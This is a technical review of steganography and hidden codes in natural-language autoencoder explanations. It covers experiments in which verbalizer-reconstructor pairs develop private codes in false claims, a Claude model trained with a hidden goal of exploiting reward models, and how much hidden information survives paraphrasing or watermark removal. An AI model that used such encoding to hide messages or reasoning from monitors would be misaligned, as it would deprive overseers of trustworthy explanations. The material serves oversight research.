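Claude had to write false statements related to the features that a model would use to predict the next words, instead of listing the features themselves. One source text advertised a workshop on arpilleras, Latin American textile pictures. In its summary, Claude wrote that they originated in Portuguese fishing villages in the fourteenth century.

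After training, the researchers had Claude Opus 4.8 rate the claims in each NLA's explanations of 1,000 new texts.

| | Ordinary summaries | False summaries |
|---|---|---|
| FVE after the warm start | 0.61 | 0.33 |
| FVE after reinforcement learning | 0.70 | 0.68 |
| Claims rated true after the warm start | 21% | 0.08% |
| Claims rated true after reinforcement learning | 7.6% | 0.7% |

Reinforcement learning closed nearly the whole gap in FVE but barely improved the accuracy of the claims. The two NLAs ended with almost the same score, although one made about eleven times as many true claims as the other. This illustrates the distinction Šekrst and Geld draw between identifying an activation and describing it.

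The researchers suggest two explanations. One is that a few true words are enough for reconstruction. Claude nearly always quoted the end of the source correctly, even when told to make every statement false. For instance, its summary of the arpillera text correctly gave the text's last word as "wheat". Explanations in this format usually have three paragraphs, and the last is about the final token. Earlier work found that deleting the last paragraph ruins the reconstruction, while deleting the other two barely affects it. When the researchers warm-started an NLA on last paragraphs alone, it reached an FVE of 0.67 after 540 steps.

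The other explanation is that the false claims contain a signal. Claude may tend to invent different falsehoods for different kinds of text, and the reconstructor could learn which falsehoods go with which activations. This would resemble subliminal learning.

The evidence favours the first explanation, since the last paragraph alone accounts for almost all of the score. Bazzani and Mossing's result with 12 tokens also supports it, in a different model. But the last paragraph isn't entirely true. One test text gave instructions for a gym exercise and broke off at "exer". The NLA that started from false summaries correctly reported this fragment, then predicted a phrase about balance drills, which the text had not mentioned.

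A false claim can still convey the right theme, as a false mention of balance drills conveys exercise. A judge would mark the claim as false, but a human reader would pick up the theme as easily as the reconstructor could, so the theme isn't hidden. To find a hidden signal, someone would have to replace false details with other false details on the same theme and see whether the reconstruction got worse.

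### Changing one claim at a time

Hiskias Dingeto did something close to this in *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, using the released NLA for Qwen2.5-7B. The experiment covered 1,517 specific claims, true and false, in explanations of ordinary web text. For each one, a judge model rewrote the explanation so that only that claim changed, to a false alternative. Dingeto then compared the reconstructions from the two versions using the score

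r̃ = (cos(ĥ, h) − c) / (1 − c)

Here c is the average cosine between a reconstruction and the activation from a different text. A score of 0 means the reconstruction matches the original activation no better than this average, and 1 means it matches perfectly. Dingeto calls a claim grounded if changing it lowers r̃ by more than a chosen threshold.

The original explanations had an average r̃ of 0.84, but very few of the claims in them were grounded.

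| Drop in r̃ required | Claims grounded | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 4.2% | 3.2–5.2% |
| 0.05 | 2.1% | 1.5–2.9% |
| 0.10 | 1.6% | 1.0–2.2% |

These results depend on precise editing. The judge used for the table made valid edits 99.3% of the time, while another judge that Dingeto tried did so only 68% of the time. Most of the second judge's invalid edits also changed the surrounding text, which made grounding look about seven times as common as it was.

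Dingeto treats the percentages as lower bounds because the method often misses information that is present. In one control, where the activation certainly contained a topic, the method detected it only 28% of the time. If it missed specific claims equally often, the true figure at the middle threshold would be about 7.5% instead of 2.1%. This crude correction suggests that most specific claims would still be ungrounded.

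This is probably the most direct evidence of slack in a full-sized NLA. If changing a detail doesn't affect the reconstruction, the training score doesn't constrain that detail. Five such details with 32 equally good alternatives each would give an explanation 25 bits of slack.

But we can't add up the details like this, because Dingeto changed only one at a time. Random variation can move r̃ by up to about 0.017, so a real effect of that size would go unnoticed. Ten changes with unnoticed effects of 0.015 each could together lower the score by 0.15. The details also have to stay close to the right theme, since the score fell almost to zero when Dingeto masked all the content words.

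The same result is evidence against the released NLA using its invented names as a private code. If the reconstructor relied on a wrong name, replacing it with another wrong name should have made the reconstruction worse, but it rarely did. A code could still exist in the phrasing or order of the text, or in combinations of claims that no single edit would reveal.

Dingeto argues that the verbalizer produces ungrounded details because the activation mostly doesn't contain the real ones. Linear probes, simple decoders trained directly on activations, recovered specific facts with about 6% accuracy after correcting for chance, compared with about 18% for the general meaning. If so, the verbalizer has learned a format that includes names and quotations, but often can't get them from the activation. The details it invents are then free choices, much like the choice between "asks" and "inquires"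 in the toy example.

In another of Dingeto's tests, the reconstructor received the source text instead of an explanation, and r̃ fell from 0.84 to 0.27. Dingeto attributes part of this gap to the reconstructor's specialisation in explanations, but most of it to extra information in the explanations. Bazzani and Mossing's experiment suggests that specialisation matters more than Dingeto thinks, because their reconstructor reached an FVE of 0.64 from 12 tokens of source text after being trained on such text. The comparison is loose, since the models and scores differ. But a large difference between two kinds of text may only mean that the reconstructor was never trained on one of them.

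### More information and more invention

Lek and colleagues asked how the truth and usefulness of explanations change as the FVE rises. To assess truth, a judge compared every claim about the source with the source itself. To assess usefulness, the judge saw only the explanation and had to answer questions about the text, such as its topic, sentiment or tense, or pick its true continuation from ten candidates.

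They also applied these tests to four NLAs that Anthropic had released.

| Target model | Claims unsupported or contradicted | Tokens in such claims | Text properties answered correctly | Continuations picked correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 92.6% | 74.8% | 79.4% | 98.0% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 83.1% | 67.5% | 84.7% | 96.6% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 76.3% | 55.4% | 85.7% | 98.2% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 76.4% | 56.9% | 82.7% | 99.0% |

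More than half the tokens in these explanations belong to claims the source does not support, yet a judge can almost always use the explanation to pick the true continuation. This test doesn't require many correct details, because the nine wrong continuations are easy to reject if the explanation gets the theme and last words right.

In the three reruns, invention increased as reconstruction improved. Lek and colleagues combined the rate of unsupported claims and the number of writing defects into one index, each measured relative to its level after the warm start. The correlation between this index and the FVE was 0.78 for Qwen, 0.96 for Gemma and 0.90 for Apertus. Any two quantities that rise during training will be strongly correlated, whether or not one causes the other, so these correlations are weaker evidence than they look. Still, the ordinary NLA in the initialisation experiment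 followed the same trend, with its share of true claims falling from 21% to 7.6%.

To test for details beyond the general theme, Lek and colleagues paired similar texts that give different answers to a question, such as "Alice lent Bob a book" and "Bob lent Alice a book" for the question of who lent the book. The judge answered each question twice, once with the explanation of the right text and once with the explanation of the other text. The separation is the logarithm of the ratio between the probabilities the judge gave the correct answer in the two cases. An explanation that mentions only a book and a loan would have a separation of zero.

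Separation rose from 0.6–1.1 nats after the warm start to 1.2–2.4 nats within a few hundred steps. Most of the rise came from the twin's explanation misleading the judge more, as we would expect if explanations became more specific. The right explanation also became more helpful. Without an explanation, the judge could only guess between two answers, so it lacked one bit of information. The right explanation supplied about 0.27 to 0.42 bits after the warm start and 0.45 to 0.71 bits later.

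The judge, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, had no part in training the NLAs, so it could not have learned a private code. Any information it extracted must have been available through ordinary reading. Training therefore increased the amount of readable information about the source in the explanations, along with the number of false claims. This makes sense if training rewards helpful words without penalizing false ones.

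Lek and colleagues also compared a frozen reconstructor with a jointly trained one in an experiment with Flow-NLA, their alternative training method. With the frozen reconstructor, explanations from step 200 scored higher than those from the start of training (0.466 compared with 0.332), so part of the verbalizer's progress didn't depend on the reconstructor learning alongside it. But the jointly trained reconstructor improved almost seven times as much on the step-200 explanations as on the earliest ones, so it was evidently adapting to the verbalizer's new wording. It may have been learning a code or only getting used to a new style, and the scores don't show which.

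### Private codes in synthetic stories

Dingeto also built a much simpler setting where it is easier to tell a code from a style. In it, small language models were trained on stories that a program generated from a template. Each story had a name, a place, an object, an activity and an ending, in that order, all drawn from short lists. The activation came from a point between the object and the activity, so it could not contain the activity or the ending.

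The verbalizer always named all five details because its warm start used descriptions of complete stories. In one story, Mia is in a forest with a compass, and later juggles and finds a bead. The explanation got only her name right but still had an r̃ of 0.94.

| Detail | Story | Explanation | Drop in r̃ when changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name | Mia | Mia | 0.01 |
| Place | forest | market | 0.10 |
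| Object | compass | mirror | 0.11 |
| Activity | juggle | paint | 0.14 |
| Ending | bead | shell | 0.00 |

The reconstructor depended on three false details and barely used the true one. The most important word was "paint", which describes something that had not yet happened when the target computed the activation. The word presumably gave the reconstructor information about the earlier part of the story, in a way that no human reader could have guessed.

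The format makes this easy. The explainer has nothing true to report in the last two details, an activity and an ending, each with eight options, so its choice of those two words could carry six bits of hidden information. That is more than half of the about 11.5 bits needed to name the first three details (from 20 names, 12 places and 12 objects). An auditor would take the two words for wrong guesses.

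Codes of this kind appeared in all five standard runs, three with these stories and two with descriptions of a marketplace. For the details these codes used, the share of grounded claims exceeded the share of true claims by 30 to 80 percentage points. One of the codes in the marketplace runs used a detail that the activation could not contain.

A false word can help a reconstructor through its ordinary meaning, as when the name of the wrong university still suggests a campus. To rule this out, Dingeto trained an independent reconstructor that had never seen the verbalizer's output. With this reconstructor, the share of coded details that were grounded fell from 0.53–0.89 to 0.08–0.23. True claims that had been grounded stayed grounded, so the new reconstructor was not simply worse. Another independent reconstructor, trained on descriptions that used different phrasing and put the details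 in a different order, gave nearly the same results. The false words must therefore have had a meaning that only the original verbalizer and reconstructor shared.

The activations contained some of the information that the explanations got wrong. In the marketplace setting, probes could recover certain details 55% to 72% of the time, but the verbalizer stated them correctly only 15% to 26% of the time. No codes appeared when Dingeto trained the target model itself to keep some of its details easy to decode.

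This is good evidence that the basic recipe can produce private codes, because nobody rewarded the pair for concealment. How often this happens in larger NLAs is much less certain. The target models had only eight layers, with activations of 256 numbers. Every explanation followed one template, which gave the pair a few fixed places to put a code and repeatedly exposed the reconstructor to the same small set of words. A useful convention would be harder to discover and learn in free text, though free text has far more places to put one.

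Dingeto found a similar pattern in Pythia-160M, a small model trained on real text. The verbalizer had to name words from the last 64 tokens. Only 6% of the 406 words it named had occurred there, but changing a word lowered r̃ by more than 0.02 in 48% of cases. The reconstructions were poor, with an average r̃ of 0.19, and a wrong word may help because it is related to the right one. The pattern is therefore compatible with a private code but isn't enough to show that one exists.

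### Information from outside the activation

Another part of the initialisation study is the clearest experiment on outside information. The researchers added the sentence "Furthermore, I think that Carthage must be destroyed" to every warm-start summary. After the warm start, the verbalizer reliably ended its explanations with this sentence, which came from the instructions for the summaries and had nothing to do with the activations.

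The sentence disappeared within 100 steps of reinforcement learning. The researchers attribute this to the 150-token limit. A sentence that never changes gives the reconstructor no information about a particular activation and takes up space that other words could use.

The KL penalty discouraged dropping the sentence. If the warm-started verbalizer wrote it in 99 of every 100 explanations, never writing it would add log₂ 100 ≈ 6.6 bits of divergence. The benefit of the extra space apparently outweighed this penalty.

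The researchers then tried something harder to remove by asking Claude to weave a love of Carthage into the summaries. Claude used metaphors, such as comparing the momentum of a list to Carthage's merchant networks. Carthage still appeared in 9% of explanations after 100 training steps and in 0.6% after 200. At the end of training, only two of 1,000 explanations mentioned it. Neither expressed any affection, and one was about Carthage College.

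This is reassuring about outside information that takes up space. It is much weaker evidence about a message hidden in the choice between equally long synonyms, because removing such a message would free no tokens and would hardly change the reward.

Outside information can also come from the verbalizer's own weights. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained an NLA for a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that other researchers had given a hidden goal. The goal was to please reward models, the systems that score answers during training, by exploiting their supposed biases. The model had learned about these biases from documents describing a fictional Oxford study. The NLA's training data contained none of these documents, but its explanations sometimes named the Oxford study, even in response to general questions about the model's goals.

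The information in the explanations may have come from the activations, as Fraser-Taliente and colleagues believe. But the verbalizer started as a copy of the same model, so its weights also contained the information. An NLA for a later layer mentioned particular biases but never reward models, which suggests that knowledge in the weights was not enough on its own. In either case, the explanations stated the information openly, so it was not a hidden payload.

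None of these studies tested fluent text for a hidden outside payload. The FVE, the edits to individual claims and the independent reconstructor detect only wording that affects reconstruction. A judge that checks claims against the source would miss a pattern in synonym choice. The researchers could follow the Carthage sentence through training because they had planted it and knew which words to search for.

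## What does paraphrasing an explanation remove, and what does it leave?

A paraphraser rewrites a text while keeping its meaning. Auditors can use one to look for a code in an explanation by checking whether rewording makes the explanation less effective. They can also use one to destroy a code without finding it. Both uses depend on the paraphraser making its own choices wherever the same meaning could be expressed in more than one way.

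In the four-word toy verbalizer, a paraphraser that receives "inquires" keeps only the fact that the passage was a question, then chooses between "asks" and "inquires" by a new coin toss. The new word still shows that the passage was a question, but if the original choice depended on politeness or a secret message, the new word carries no trace of either.

To put this in bits, write m for the meaning of an explanation Z. The sampling entropy then has two parts:

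H(Z | h) = H(m | h) + H(Z | m, h)

The first part is the verbalizer's freedom in what to state, and the second is its freedom in how to state it. An ideal paraphraser works only from m, so by the data-processing inequality its text can't contain more information about a hidden message than m does. It therefore removes anything hidden only in the wording, but information carried by the choice of ideas can survive.

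Real paraphrasers copy many of the original words and sometimes change the meaning. The distinction between wording and meaning is also unclear, since a careful paraphraser might treat the formality of "inquires" as part of the meaning and preserve it.

### The test on trained NLAs

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues transformed NLA explanations in several ways, gave the new versions to the reconstructor and measured the change in FVE. A sharp drop would suggest that the verbalizer had learned to encode information beyond the plain meaning.

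| Transformation | What it disrupts | Effect on FVE |
|---|---|---|
| Shuffling the snippets | Order | Small drop |
| Paraphrasing | Wording | Small drop |
| Translating into French | Almost every token | Small drop |
| Rewriting for coherence | Wording and contradictory claims | Large drop |
| Summarising in two or three sentences | Wording and much of the detail | Large drop |

The French result is the most striking because the reconstructor had learned from explanations in English. If it relied on particular English words or on punctuation, translation should have ruined the reconstruction. A code based on shades of meaning could still survive translation, because French also has more and less formal verbs for asking. Shuffling the five snippets is a narrower test, since their order can carry at most log₂ 120 ≈ 6.9 bits.

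For the first three transformations, the FVE gap between original and transformed explanations did not widen over training. This trend matters more than the size of the gap, because a reconstructor would probably do slightly worse on unfamiliar phrasing even without a code. If a code developed during joint training, the gap should widen as the reconstructor came to depend on it. The trend is less informative about patterns already in the wording after the warm start, because removing them could lower the FVE by a similar amount throughout training.

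The developers concluded that there was little evidence of steganography. They attributed the large drops to lost information, since a coherence rewrite removes contradictory claims and a summary compresses everything. Lost information must explain at least part of the drop for summaries, because four or five detailed snippets don't fit into two or three sentences.

The explanation is less certain for the coherence rewrites. In Dingeto's synthetic stories, the private codes were in false claims, and a rewrite that removes contradictions is likely to remove false claims. The FVE would then fall whether the rewrite had destroyed a code or only useful content. In the developers' deletion experiment, removing a false claim usually did less harm than removing a true one, so the drop is a little puzzling. But that experiment removed one claim at a time, and a rewrite may remove several that partly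 duplicate each other.

The gap for these two transformations may also have grown late in training. A developing code would cause this, but so would the steady decline in writing quality, which probably gave the later rewrites more contradictions to remove. Deleting the same number of claims at random and comparing the damage would be a useful control. Scoring both versions with an independent reconstructor would also help.

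### What an unchanged FVE can hide

The test can reveal only payloads that the reconstructor uses. If an outside message is hidden in the choice between interchangeable synonyms, as in the toy example, paraphrasing changes the FVE exactly as it would without the message. A threshold that raises a false alarm for 5% of clean explanations will also raise an alarm for 5% of explanations with the message, so the test has no statistical power to detect it.

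The paraphrase may still have destroyed the message, so rewording can protect against an outside payload that the FVE can't detect.

A steady FVE also doesn't guarantee that a paraphrase has kept the meaning. Šekrst and Geld imagine an explanation with two clauses. The first says that a state responds to words like "sorry" and "unfortunately", and the second says that the state is the model deciding to soften bad news. The reconstructor may rely only on the first clause. Someone could then delete the second, or replace it with a false claim that the model is estimating the reader's social class, and the FVE would hardly change as long as the new wording didn't alter the reconstruction.

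Their example is hypothetical, but the published evidence doesn't rule it out. As Šekrst and Geld point out, all the claims in the deletion experiment were about the input text rather than what the model was doing with it. A paraphraser could distort claims about what the model was doing, which is often what an auditor most wants to know, without the FVE revealing the distortion.

### How many bits get through

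Roger and Greenblatt (2023), in *Preventing Language Models From Hiding Their Reasoning*, made an early estimate of how much hidden information survives paraphrasing. They built six codes for hiding random messages in a model's answers, had GPT-3.5 paraphrase the answers, and counted how often a decoder recovered the whole message. Before paraphrasing, some codes delivered several bits per answer without noticeably harming quality, but almost all delivered less than two bits afterwards.

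Roger and Greenblatt give this as 3 bits per kilobyte, which is rounded up slightly. The average answer was between 748 and 1,310 bytes long, depending on the model and the questions, so two bits per answer is between 1.5 and 2.7 bits per kilobyte. At four characters per token, a 150-token explanation is about 0.6 kilobytes and would hold just under two bits at the rate of 3 bits per kilobyte.

This is a tiny share of the available entropy. Answers from Llama-2-7B-Chat to general instructions had an average entropy of 783 bits, so two bits is about 0.3% of it. (These answers averaged 1,274 characters, which works out at roughly 2.5 bits per token. That is lower than the 3.52 measured when the base version of the model continued web pages, but still a lot of room for a model tuned to chat.)

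The estimate is an average, so it can hide large individual leaks. Roger and Greenblatt treat each message as either fully recovered or fully scrambled. If a fraction f of n-bit messages is recovered, the capacity for large n is roughly fn. Two of their codes used 30-bit messages. If a message of that length were recovered from one answer in 15, their full formula would give a capacity of about 1.6 bits per answer, even though that one answer had leaked all 30 bits.

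The estimate also covers only the codes they built. The few that delivered more than one bit after paraphrasing harmed the answers most, which is some reassurance, but a better code might do less harm.

Researchers at Anthropic used paraphrasing in 2025 to check whether a model's written reasoning contained a code. They took 10,000 correct solutions to mathematics problems by an early version of Claude 3.7 Sonnet and had another model paraphrase them. They then trained one copy of the base model on the originals and another on the paraphrases. Both copies reached nearly the same accuracy on a standard mathematics test, so any code in the wording can't have contributed much to the accuracy.

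How much a hidden code could have contributed depends on how thoroughly the paraphraser changed the text. If the paraphraser broke only a fifth of the links between wording and hidden content, the code's full contribution could be five times the measured gap, or about seven percentage points of accuracy. Writing out the reasoning raised accuracy by more than 50 points. The same correction applies to the NLA test. If a paraphrase changes a fifth of the relevant word choices and lowers the FVE by 0.02, those choices might contribute as much as 0.1 to the FVE, assuming the loss grows in proportion to the number changed.

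### Codes built to survive changes

Steganography researchers measure robustness by how many message bits arrive wrong. If errors strike at random with probability p, the rate at which a message can get through reliably is

effective rate = raw rate × (1 − H₂(p))

Here H₂(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p), the entropy of a coin flip that lands heads with probability p. The subtracted term is the share of capacity that error correction uses.

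Suppose a code puts one bit in each token of a 150-token explanation, and a paraphrase flips 11% of the bits. H₂(0.11) is almost exactly 0.5, so half the rate remains and the explanation can still deliver about 75 bits. If the paraphrase flips 25% of the bits, 19% of the rate remains, or about 28 bits. At 50%, each received bit is random and no information remains.

This shows how thorough a paraphraser has to be. If it copies most synonyms and redraws the rest at random between two options, half of the redrawn ones will match the original by luck. It would have to redraw 22% of the choices to cause 11% errors, and even redrawing half of them would leave 19% of the capacity. (This assumes that the code needs only the words themselves, as in the toy example.)

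High-capacity codes are far more fragile, because the receiver has to recompute the probability of every token. *STEAD* (Qi, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) explains that each probability depends on all the earlier tokens, so one changed token can corrupt the rest of the message. Their method hides a small, fixed number of bits at positions that a diffusion language model fills in independently in the same step, and repeats the bits for error correction. It can withstand a limited number of inserted, deleted or substituted tokens.

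In *Robust Coverless Linguistic Steganography via Sentence Embedding Space with Global Resynchronization*, Xiong, Lu and colleagues (2026) compared several codes after a program had fully paraphrased the text. Three token-based codes had 39% to 61% of their bits wrong, and two others, Discop and STEAD, lost the message completely. Their own code, which depends on the meaning of whole sentences, had only 0.4% of its bits wrong.

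Codes that are more robust to edits carry less information. When Xiong and colleagues changed 5% of the words instead of paraphrasing, the effective rate of the fastest code fell from 2.47 bits per token to 0.07, while the rate of their own code fell only from 0.14 to 0.13. Over 150 tokens, the fastest code drops from about 370 bits to 11, and theirs from about 21 to 20.

The slow code had the same error rate after paraphrasing, so it could also deliver about 20 bits in 150 paraphrased tokens. That is more than 30 bits per kilobyte, ten times Roger and Greenblatt's figure, so their figure is not a general upper limit. However, the comparison favours the newer code because it sends existing sentences chosen from a shared collection, which don't have to answer a question or describe an activation. The paraphraser also reworded the sentences without reorganising the whole text.

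FSBTS, another code in the comparison that relies on meaning, has an error rate close to the 11% in the example. After paraphrasing, 10.9% of the bits that arrived were wrong, and 27% of the message was missing. Xiong and colleagues count each missing bit as a coin toss, which gives a combined error rate of 21% and leaves a quarter of the capacity. If the receiver can tell which bits are missing, about 37% of the capacity remains (0.73 × 0.50). Counting missing bits as coin tosses can therefore overstate how much capacity paraphrasing removes.

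### Watermarks after rewording

A watermark needs to carry less information than a hidden message, and its owner can often look for evidence of it across a lot of text. According to the summary of research in *SemTrace* (2026), repeated paraphrasing can greatly weaken watermark detectors, but some evidence survives moderate rewriting if the detector sees enough text.

Paraphrasing can weaken a green-list watermark. If 132 of an explanation's 150 tokens are green, when chance would give 75, the excess of 57 is about nine standard deviations. If only a quarter of the tokens survive rewording next to the same neighbour, the excess shrinks to about 14, or just over two standard deviations, which is weak evidence of a watermark.

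But auditors usually use more than one explanation. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, for example, sampled explanations at 50 tokens of each transcript to measure whether Claude seemed to recognise that it was being tested. Across 50 explanations like this one, the excess that survives paraphrasing would be about 16 standard deviations. So even if a paraphrase removes nearly all the evidence from each explanation, what remains might still be obvious when the explanations are analysed together.

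Newer watermarks depend on the meaning of sentences instead of on tokens. A program represents each sentence as a vector, called a sentence embedding, so that sentences with similar meanings have similar vectors. A secret key divides the space of vectors into regions, and the generator favours sentences that fall in certain regions. SemStamp, an early example, generates candidate sentences and rejects those in the wrong regions. A paraphrase usually stays in the same region as the original sentence.

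These marks have had their own weaknesses. In SemStamp, the favoured regions depend on the preceding sentence, so changing one sentence can spoil the evidence from the next. *AliMark* (2026) reports that automated paraphrasers often split or merge sentences, which can break earlier sentence-level watermarks catastrophically. Reordering sentences causes a similar problem, which *SAMark* (2026) avoids by basing each sentence's favoured region on that sentence's own meaning. In *SemField*, Gumma, Majumdar and Poria (2026) add up a signal over the whole document, so sentence order doesn't matter. They report better results than 12 recent methods.

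Translation is no longer a reliable way to remove a watermark either. In *Robust Text Watermarking for Large Language Models via Dual Semantic Embeddings*, Schäfer, Pilaszewicz and Wunder (2026) combine embeddings of tokens with embeddings of their context and report particularly good robustness to translation. A mark of one of these kinds might therefore survive the shuffling, paraphrasing or French translation in the NLA test, and it would not show up in the FVE before or after those changes.

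Favouring certain meanings can change the statistics of the text, which gives an auditor another way to detect the mark. Huo, Liu and colleagues (2025) say in *PMark* that earlier methods which generate and reject sentences often distort the text's distribution significantly, and they designed theirs to avoid this. An explanation also has few places for such a mark. If half of all meanings count as favoured, all five snippets in an explanation will be favoured by chance once in 32 explanations on average, so detecting the mark with confidence would take many explanations. A verbalizer that has to describe a particular activation also can't choose its meanings freely.

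### Can enough rewriting remove any mark?

In *Watermarks in the Sand* (2023), Zhang, Edelman and colleagues proved that, under two assumptions, a determined attacker can remove any watermark from a text without lowering its quality. The attacker doesn't need the key, or even to know which watermark is in use. The first assumption is that the attacker can judge the quality of a text. The second is that the attacker can make small random changes that have a reasonable chance of preserving quality, and that enough of these changes can lead to almost any other good text.

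The attacker makes one small change after another and keeps only those that don't lower the quality. After enough steps, the result is close to a random draw from all the good texts. A watermark that rarely raises false alarms can appear in only a small share of those texts, so the final text is probably unmarked.

Zhang and colleagues tried this on three watermarks in text from Llama-2-7B. The average evidence for each watermark fell from 3.5–8.2 standard deviations to 0.7–1.6, below the usual detection threshold. GPT-4 rated the new versions only slightly worse than the originals, with an average score of about −0.08 on a scale from −1 to 1.

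*Sandcastles in the Storm* (2025) examines the assumption that an attacker can reach other texts by making repeated changes. The changes must not trap the attacker in one cluster of similar texts, and the attacker must know how many to make. That number is hard to estimate when a prompt has very many acceptable answers, which is also when the text has the most room for a watermark.

For explanations, the more important limitation is how quality is defined. Zhang and colleagues' attack can change an essay's meaning, because the attacker only needs another essay that would get the same grade, but an auditor needs a description of this particular activation. If "quality" includes every true detail in the original, the attacker can't change those details, and a mark carried by the choice of details may survive.

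An auditor could instead use the reconstruction score as the measure of quality. Random changes that kept the score would gradually replace everything the score doesn't depend on, which is the slack. With enough changes, this would remove outside payloads, including those in the choice of details. It would also replace true statements with false ones whenever the difference didn't affect the reconstruction, and the text could become unreadable because the score doesn't require readability.

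### The cost of stronger rewriting

Roger and Greenblatt found that even ordinary paraphrasing lowered the performance of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 by 8% on general instructions. On mathematics problems the loss was very small, and the paraphrased reasoning kept almost all of GPT-4's advantage over GPT-3.5, even though GPT-3.5 did the paraphrasing. The losses may differ because a mathematical solution depends on a few clear steps, while a general answer also depends on its phrasing and choice of examples.

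One recommendation is to use a paraphraser too weak to read a hidden code, because a model that could read it might reproduce it. But a weak paraphraser may also fail to understand which details matter or to think of a good replacement. This is a particular problem with NLA explanations, which often contain details that look odd. Without the source text, a paraphraser can't tell whether an odd detail is meaningful or invented.

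Making the text more general would remove more of a payload, and many of the details it removed would be false anyway. But it could also remove the occasional true detail that matters. In the audit of the Claude model with a hidden goal, some explanations mentioned the fictional Oxford study, and the graders accepted naming that study as one way to identify the root cause of the model's behaviour. Rewriting "the Oxford study" as "some research" would have removed one of the best clues in the audit, along with a few bits of possible payload.

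## How can unused capacity be measured?

Whether stronger rewriting is worth the loss of useful clues depends on how much information an explanation could hide. An auditor can estimate this by counting the bits in the text or by comparing how much information different readers get from it.

### A bit budget

Rearranging the definition of mutual information gives a budget for an explanation Z:

H(Z) = I(Z; h) + H(Z | h)

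The first part is the information about the activation h, and the second is the sampling entropy.

The sampling entropy is fairly easy to estimate. The verbalizer assigns a probability p to each token it writes, so an auditor with its weights can sample explanations for many activations, sum −log₂ p over the tokens in each explanation, and average the sums. The estimate is unbiased but has random error. It is slightly too high for a reader who sees only characters, because different token sequences can spell the same text.

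The total, H(Z), is harder to estimate because it depends on how probable an explanation is across all activations. One way is to train another language model on explanations without showing it the activations, then average −log₂ q over new explanations, where q is the probability this model gives to each one. The result is too high by the KL divergence between the true distribution and the model's. If that divergence is 0.2 bits per token, the estimate for a 150-token explanation is 30 bits too high. The estimate of I(Z; h) is too high by the same amount, because it is the estimate of H(Z) minus the sampling entropy.

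Averaging the verbalizer's own probabilities over a sample of activations avoids training another model, but it can badly underestimate I(Z; h). If the sample has N activations, including the one the explanation describes, the estimate cannot exceed log₂ N. A million activations would give at most 20 bits, however much information the explanation contained.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used a similar quantity to choose the constant that multiplies an activation before the verbalizer receives it. They trained the verbalizer on the warm-start summaries, once with correct labels and once with randomised ones, and compared the final losses. With randomised labels, the activation doesn't help predict the summary, so the loss approaches the full entropy of the summaries, while with correct labels it approaches the entropy that remains once the activation is known. The difference roughly measures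 how much information the summaries share with the activations. Both losses are too high by unknown amounts, so the difference may be too large or too small.

As an invented example of the budget, suppose explanations are 150 tokens long and average 3 bits of entropy per token, and half of the total is sampling entropy. Suppose also that reaching the FVE requires at least 100 bits of information about the activation, a figure that could come from a rate-distortion estimate.

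| Part of the budget | Bits |
|---|---|
| Information about the activation that the score requires | 100 |
| Other information about the activation | 125 |
| Sampling entropy | 225 |
| Total | 450 |

The slack is then at most 350 bits. It may be less, because a real reconstructor probably also depends on some of the other 125 bits.

The 225 bits of sampling entropy are unused capacity, because a random-looking message can replace the sampler's random numbers without changing the average score. A sender could also use only above-average explanations and lose little capacity. If the possible explanations for an activation are about equally probable and a quarter of them score well enough, using only that quarter loses log₂ 4 = 2 bits.

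In practice, the capacity a sender could use is much less than 350 bits. Putting an outside message into the 125 bits would change how the wording depends on the activation, which the KL penalty discourages. That leaves 225 bits, and only a receiver who has the activation can recover close to that many. In the two-word watermarking example, a receiver without the word probabilities got 0.28 bits for each bit of entropy, which would be 63 of the 225 bits here. A message that had to survive paraphrasing would be even shorter.

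The budget also doesn't separate hidden information from plain information. In the Korean culture example, the bits about the activation would include both the plain statement that a student organisation is promoting an event and anything that only the reconstructor can decode. Telling the two apart requires a measure that depends on the reader.

### Information that a reader can use

Anwar, Piskorz and colleagues (2026), in *A Decision-Theoretic Formalisation of Steganography With Applications to LLM Monitoring*, measure information by how much it helps a reader with a task. Let Y be the right answer, X what the reader is told about the task, and V a group of possible readers. U_V(Y | X) is the best average score that any reader in the group can achieve without the text Z, and U_V(Y | X, Z) is the best average score with it. The usable information is the difference:

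I_V(Z → Y | X) = U_V(Y | X, Z) − U_V(Y | X)

If the score is accuracy and a text raises the best accuracy a reader can achieve from 50% to 80%, the text contains 30 percentage points of usable information. A French text contains no usable information for people who read only English, however high its entropy. If the score is the logarithm of the probability that a reader gives to the right answer, usable information is measured in bits. Anwar and colleagues prefer accuracy because comparing probabilities across language models is unreliable and sensitive to differences in style.

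Processing a text can't increase its mutual information with the answer, but it can increase the usable information. Bazzani and Mossing found this for the native language of essay writers, the age of bloggers and the period of old books. With almost all of 32 phrasings of the question, Qwen3-8B was more accurate when it read four to eight NLA explanations than when it read the document itself. The explanations describe activations that Qwen had computed from the document, so the clues were presumably already in the activations, in a form Qwen couldn't report. Claude Opus 4.8 could use the text directly, and was much more accurate than Qwen when both read only the text.

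### The steganographic gap

If a text contains a private code, it should be more useful to a reader who knows the code than to an equally able reader who doesn't. Anwar and colleagues call the first reader the Receiver and the second the Sentinel. The steganographic gap is the difference in usable information between them:

Δ = I_receiver − I_comparison

The normalised gap divides this by what the receiver gains:

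Δ / I_receiver = 1 − I_comparison / I_receiver

Suppose both readers are right 50% of the time without the text, and with it the receiver is right 90% of the time and the comparison reader 60%. The gap between their gains is 40 − 10 = 30 percentage points. The normalised gap is 30/40 = 0.75, which means the comparison reader misses three quarters of what the receiver gains from the text.

Anwar and colleagues first tested the measure on texts with a known amount of concealment. Qwen2.5-14B wrote out its reasoning for mathematics problems, multiple-choice questions and puzzles about sequences of coin flips. As the receiver, it then answered using the original reasoning, while another copy of the model was given the same reasoning with some words in a simple cipher. The normalised gap rose smoothly from 0 when no words were in cipher to 1 when all of them were.

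They also trained versions of Qwen2.5-3B to solve the coin puzzles. One reasoned in plain words, another wrote "Sun" for heads and "Moon" for tails, and a third could also write "East" for heads and "West" for tails.

| Receiver's code words | Comparison reader's code words | Normalised gap |
|---|---|---|
| Sun, East, Moon, West | None | 0.92 |
| Sun, Moon | None | 0.70 |
| Sun, East, Moon, West | Sun, Moon | 0.29 |

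The gap was about zero when both readers were the same model. In each of the last two rows, the comparison reader lacks two code words, but the gap is more than twice as large when it has no code words at all, so counting unfamiliar words isn't enough. A reader that has "Sun" and "Moon" can presumably work out much of the rest.

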